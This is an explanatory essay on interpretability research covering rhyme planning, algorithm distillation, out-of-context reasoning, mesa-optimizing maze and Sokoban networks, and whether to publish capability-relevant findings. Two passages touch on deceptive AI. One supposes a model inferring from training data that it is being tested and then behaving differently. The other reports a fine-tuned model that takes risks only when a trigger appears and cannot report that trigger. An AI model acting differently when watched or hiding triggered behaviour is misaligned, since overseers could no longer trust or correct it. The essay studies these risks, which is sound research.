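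When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also inserted unrelated words as planned endings in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the original couplet, changing the planned word worked only at the line break. The plan also affected words earlier in the line, such as the "like" that introduces the comparison with a rabbit.

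A line break has little content of its own, so storing a planned word there resembles using a register token, but the circuit is different. The experiments show the model storing a planned word and writing towards it, but they don't show it climbing through a chain of facts or joining partial paths. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

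Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also gives an example that is closer to merging. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and the model then combines the two to get 95. Claude again solves parts of a problem in parallel, but these parts are properties of one number rather than sections of a plan.

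Later studies disagree about how common rhyme planning is. *What's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents the upcoming rhyme at the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which it chooses the following words to reach that rhyme. The paper reports that, across many models, adding a vector at the end of the first line changes both the rhyme and the words that lead up to it, and it calls this kind of planning universal.

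Ma and Rui found much less evidence of planning in *Where's the Plan?*. They could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and more easily in larger models, but activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. The two results may be compatible, because adding a strong signal can change what a model writes even if the model doesn't normally depend on a plan stored at that position. The patching result is more informative for the scratchpad question because it tests what the model already uses. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme held in early 2025, likewise found that the small model Gemma-2-2B often wrote code by improvising one token at a time.

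Sonakshi Chauhan and three colleagues, another team from the programme, intervened on punctuation tokens in several language models. GPT-2 relied heavily on these tokens across several layers, a DeepSeek model did so in only one layer, and Gemma did not rely on them at all. Storing information in punctuation is similar to the tree network's use of a comma as a register, but that is only one part of the network's strategy. The finding does not show backward chaining, and the differences between models make it unlikely that all transformers use punctuation this way.

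Some of the most detailed work on logical reasoning in larger models concerns written steps instead. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, gave Llama, Qwen and Phi models worked examples in which each step chooses some known facts and a rule to apply to them. They used activation patching to find the attention heads behind these choices. Switching off about 3% of all heads reduced the accuracy of the reasoning steps to nearly zero, while switching off the same number at random reduced it far less.

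Heads in earlier layers tended to retrieve facts and rules, and later heads used them to choose the next step. This retrieval loosely resembles the lookup in a deduction head, but Nguyen and colleagues found neither the tree network's circuit nor its strategy for long paths. The models wrote down each conclusion before moving on, so they did not need to store a chain of partial results internally.

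## Projects on in-context reinforcement learning and out-of-context learning

The tree-search network's prompt contains all the information it needs, including the goal and the full list of edges. In two other projects, Levoso planned to study networks that lack some of this information. One network has to discover its goal by trial and error, and the other has to combine facts it saw only in training. Neither project seems to have led to published findings, but other researchers have since made progress on both topics.

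### Algorithm distillation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, and this normally changes its weights. In the DeepMind paper *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues reported that a transformer can get better at a new task while its weights stay fixed.

They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks. They saved the whole history of each run, from the agent's clumsy first attempts to its competent last ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the agents' actions by minimizing

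$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here *a* is the action the agent took at step *t* of task *n*, *o* is what it observed then, and *h* is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The loss is low when the transformer gives a high probability to the actions the agents took. Each training sequence covers several episodes, or attempts at the same task, so the agent often improves as the sequence goes on. Laskin and colleagues argue that the transformer must learn how the agent improves to predict its later actions well.

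To test this, they gave the transformer a new task and an empty context, which then filled with its own actions and rewards. One environment, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal. The agent receives its coordinates and earns a reward for reaching the goal. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the goal stays in the same place across episodes.

The transformer improved over successive episodes in every environment tested, while a transformer trained only on the behaviour of expert agents mostly did not. The first transformer also learned from less experience than the algorithms it imitated, partly because those algorithms spread their experience over many agents running in parallel.

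### Marks's simpler explanation

If the transformer runs a learning algorithm internally, it could be an example of mesa-optimization. Sam Marks doubted this because the tasks are so simple and so similar to one another. In Dark Room, a single successful episode reveals the goal. The transformer could do well by returning to wherever an earlier episode earned its reward, or by wandering as an untrained agent would if no episode had earned one. The training data contains plenty of this wandering, since every training history starts with an incompetent agent.

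This rule can also explain why training on experts failed. Experts reach the goal in every episode, so the training data contains no failures and the transformer cannot learn to look elsewhere after one.

Some of DeepMind's other experiments are harder to explain with Marks's rule. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The training data included fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 (81²) possible combinations of locations, yet the transformer performed almost optimally on mostly new combinations. It therefore cannot have memorized each task, but it could have used a slightly longer version of Marks's rule, in which it returns to two rewarding places in order.

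The better evidence against him comes from a bandit task, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of ten arms and tries to find those that give rewards. The reward was usually under odd-numbered arms in training and even-numbered ones in testing. The transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it was not just repeating a preference from training. Arms in a bandit task typically give rewards at random, each at its own rate, so one reward is weak evidence that an arm is the best, and the transformer probably had to take several results into account. Even so, this is a very simple kind of learning, with no navigation and no delay between an action and its reward.

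Laskin and colleagues also found that the transformer needed two to four episodes in its context to learn a nearly optimal strategy. That fits both explanations, because Marks's rule also requires an earlier success in the context.

Marks said he would change his mind if a model trained on Dark Room could learn a substantially different task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. He would take that as strong evidence of a fairly general learning algorithm.

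### Levoso's plan to look inside the model

In *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*, Levoso planned to train similar transformers on small grid-world tasks and find out whether Marks was right about them. Levoso also wanted to see whether the answer changed with the size of the model and the number of training tasks. DeepMind's transformer had four layers, and Levoso hoped an even smaller one would work.

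The project was close to Levoso's master's thesis, which applied decision transformers to MineRL, an environment based on the game Minecraft. Levoso regarded an algorithm distillation model as a decision transformer that receives several episodes in its prompt but no target for future reward. Joseph Bloom had already presented an interactive app for studying decision transformers in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*. Levoso considered starting from Bloom's code so that the team could write artificial histories and see how the model responded.

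Levoso deliberately left the individual experiments open, but artificial histories could help. In one such history, the agent might earn a reward in a corner of the room in one episode, then go back to that corner in the next ten and get nothing. A model following the simplest form of Marks's rule would return to the corner again, while a model that tracks how much reward each place gives would eventually try somewhere else. Activation patching could show whether the model's choice depends on the single rewarded step or on an estimate that it updates over many episodes.

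In the later proposal *Out-of-context learning interpretability*, Levoso reported having "managed to train a model to do this task" during 2023, which got the project past its first practical obstacle. By then Levoso had moved on to the graph problems that led to the tree-search paper, though the proposal does not give that as a reason for leaving the earlier project. No analysis of the trained model seems to have followed.

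The closest later result concerns a much larger model. Demircan and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. They then looked for a quantity that many reinforcement learning algorithms use, the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

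*V(s)* is the total future reward the agent expects from situation *s*, *r* is the reward it has just received, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive when things turn out better than expected, and the agent can use it to correct its expectations.

Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler features, and found features that closely tracked this error. Intervening on those features disrupted the model's learning, so the features played a part in it. This is good evidence that a transformer can run something like a reinforcement learning algorithm in context. It doesn't settle the argument about DeepMind's model, because Llama learned from an enormous amount of text rather than from agents' learning histories. A four-layer transformer trained on Dark Room could still be using Marks's shortcut.

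### Combining facts from separate training examples

Levoso's next project concerned what a network can do with facts that are not in its prompt. In *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans uses a simple inference to illustrate the difference between in-context and out-of-context reasoning. A language model can conclude B from a prompt that contains "A implies B" and "A". In the out-of-context version, the two premises appear in separate training documents, and the model must answer without seeing them again or writing out its reasoning.

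This matters for safety because a model might combine facts from separate training documents to learn things about its own situation that no single document states. For example, it might work out that someone is testing it and then behave differently. Levoso hoped that studying the general mechanism would help explain how situational awareness and deception could arise.

*Meta- (out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), one of the papers that prompted the project, found a related effect in which language models more readily absorb the content of text that is, or seems to be, broadly useful, such as true statements or text from an authoritative source. Another inspiration was the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A".

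Levoso proposed studying a minimal version of the problem by training a small network on A → B and B → C, then testing whether it could also produce A → C. Abhay Sheshadri, a fellow lead author of the tree-search paper, helped come up with the idea.

A network trained separately on A → B and B → C could get from A to C in at least two ways. It could retrieve B when it sees A, then use B in a later layer to retrieve C. This resembles climbing two edges of a tree, except that the tree-search network can look up each edge in its prompt, while this network must have both links in its weights. Training on the links separately gives it no obvious reason to put B → C in a layer after the one that retrieves B. Alternatively, the network could join the links during training and afterward go directly from A to C. Levoso wanted to know how training produces such inferences and whether models learn more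 complicated ones.

The test needs a way to ask for C, because a network that has learned A → B will naturally output B when given A. One option would be to include the conclusions of some chains in training, to teach the network what the question means, and then test it on chains for which training included only the links. Levoso left the format open and made finding the simplest workable setup the first step.

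Levoso thought the experiment might well fail, because the existing papers had mostly fine-tuned large language models. The effect could depend on model size, or on training on a lot of text containing logical relationships. Krasheninnikov et al. had also found their effect in an artificial image task, which was slightly encouraging because it showed that the effect does not depend on language. However, deciding which information to absorb is a different skill from chaining two facts together.

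If small networks failed, one option was to fine-tune an existing language model. Levoso also planned to switch to the algorithm distillation project if the team still had no working model after a few weeks. That project already had a trained model, which some of the team could also work on while the others wrote the basic code. If things went well, the team would look for the same structures in real language models such as Pythia or GPT-2.

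Levoso led the project at AI Safety Camp in 2024 with Luan Fletcher, Leo Mckee-Reid, Andrei Cristea, Florian van der Steen, Nikita Menon and Kunvar Thaman. Its listed output is a code repository called `aisc_oocl_experiments`. There does not seem to be a paper or post reporting the team's findings, so it is unclear whether a small network ever passed the A → C test or whether the team fell back on the other project.

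### A simple mechanism in a larger model

Other researchers later found a simple explanation for some kinds of out-of-context reasoning. Two of the tasks they studied come from *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one, a language model trains on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. It can then state that the city is Paris and answer other questions about it, even though no single training example is enough to identify the city. In the other, the model trains on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and learns to describe the function.

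In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied these tasks in Gemma 3 12B. They also trained the model to make either risky or safe choices and tested whether it would describe itself accordingly. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the original weights without changing them. Adding LoRA to a single layer worked at least as well as adding it to every layer, which made the change much easier to study.

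They then measured what the addition contributed at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions nearly all lay along the same direction. In effect, fine-tuning had added a steering vector, a fixed vector that pushes the model's activations towards some concept:

$$x \leftarrow x + v$$

Wang and colleagues checked this by extracting the vector and adding it to the original model, which reproduced some of the effect. They also trained such vectors from scratch, and these matched or beat the LoRA versions on the successful tasks. For the model trained to be safe, many of the words most closely associated with the extracted vector related to caution.

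Their tentative explanation is that the model already has the relevant concept and uses it in many ways, so fine-tuning only needs to activate it. For cities and functions, the trained vector acts only on the code name, such as "City 12345". Once the model treats that name as if it meant Paris, it can use what it has learned about Paris.

This resembles Levoso's test, because a model that says which country City 12345 is in has gone from the code name to Paris and from Paris to France, two links it learned at different times. The vector changes the code name's representation early enough for later layers to use what the model has already learned about Paris, which suggests how the model can do this. A small network could perhaps pass the A → C test in the same way, by making its representation of A resemble that of B in an early layer.

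But Gemma started with a rich concept of Paris and had used it extensively in earlier training. Levoso's toy network would have to learn both links from scratch, and might store them in incompatible ways. The mechanism also looks less simple on closer inspection. The trained vectors for cities and functions bore little resemblance to the difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the code name, which was the obvious candidate. Training from different random starting points also produced quite different vectors.

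One vector does not explain every case either. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A constant vector was enough to produce this behaviour, but the model could not report that it had a trigger. The model trained with LoRA also could not report this, so the experiment does not show whether successful reporting would require something more complicated than a constant vector. *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a primer by Evans, applies the term "out-of-context reasoning" to abilities as different as doing multi-step arithmetic without written steps and judging the reliability of sources, and it would be surprising if they all used the same mechanism.

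### Would studying planning give only "boring" results?

Levoso's doubt that findings about planning would be interesting or would generalize was one reason for making out-of-context learning the main project.

An example from early 2023 already fit this worry. A researcher at the safety organization FAR AI was looking for networks that plan, and studied one that solves mazes by repeating the same computation. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* reports that the network rules out squares that lead nowhere, then the squares that have become dead ends as a result, until only the route is left. This works well in a maze without loops, but the network never compares possible plans, and the method is little use for other problems.

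That result led FAR AI researchers to study a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (2026) reports finding the network's plans, its model of how moves change the puzzle, and something like an estimate of how good a plan is. The paper calls the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. Levoso was therefore probably too pessimistic about what such work could find. The second half of his worry remains, because the Sokoban network is specialized and, unlike a transformer, can reuse the same layers many times before choosing a move.

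Another group at AI Safety Camp worked on similar questions without Levoso. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) described plans to study transformers that solve mazes. Tilman Räuker posted the plans on LessWrong in May 2023 under the name tilker. Levoso is not among the nine team members named in the post, and nothing in the comments suggests any involvement. Levoso is also not listed as an author of the paper that followed, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*.

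That team found that a linear probe could reconstruct the maze from the activations at a single token, and that one attention head consistently attended to neighbouring squares that the path could reach. The larger of its two main models reached the target in 99.2% of mazes of one standard type, but only 84.0% of its paths avoided crossing walls. The paper therefore shows that the model represents the maze, but doesn't show that the model searches through it.

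### Publishing results that could also make AI more capable

In the second proposal, Levoso says that understanding AI systems and making them more capable are "intrinsically linked", because a project that produces useful understanding is also more likely to produce something that improves performance. The balance between the two varies by project, but Levoso thinks researchers should normally publish.

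Part of the argument is that the rest of the field will spend a lot of money looking for the same improvements by trial and error. If so, keeping an insight secret delays progress only a little, while publishing it gives safety researchers an understanding that trial and error would not provide. This is reasonable for small projects, but an explanation that lets a company skip years of trial and error could do real harm, even if the company would eventually have found the same improvements. Levoso does not estimate how often that might happen.

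Levoso was more cautious about sharing code than findings. As far as Levoso knew, no open-source version of algorithm distillation existed at the time, so releasing one might have sped up that line of research. Levoso proposed waiting until someone else had released a replication. This avoids being the first to speed up the research, but it leaves the decision to the least worried team, and if every team followed the same rule, nobody would release anything.

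Levoso thought stricter secrecy, of the kind the AI company Conjecture seemed to be aiming for, would "probably be better" but wasn't necessary for a project this small. Levoso would have worried more about a project that trained state-of-the-art models. Levoso also thought a dangerous result was unlikely in either project, so a detailed procedure for handling one may have seemed unnecessary. The team would discuss whether to publish such a result once it had found one. By that point several people would know the result and have an interest in getting credit for it, and the team would have little to guide it, because the proposals name no outside reviewer and set no test for what counts as too dangerous.
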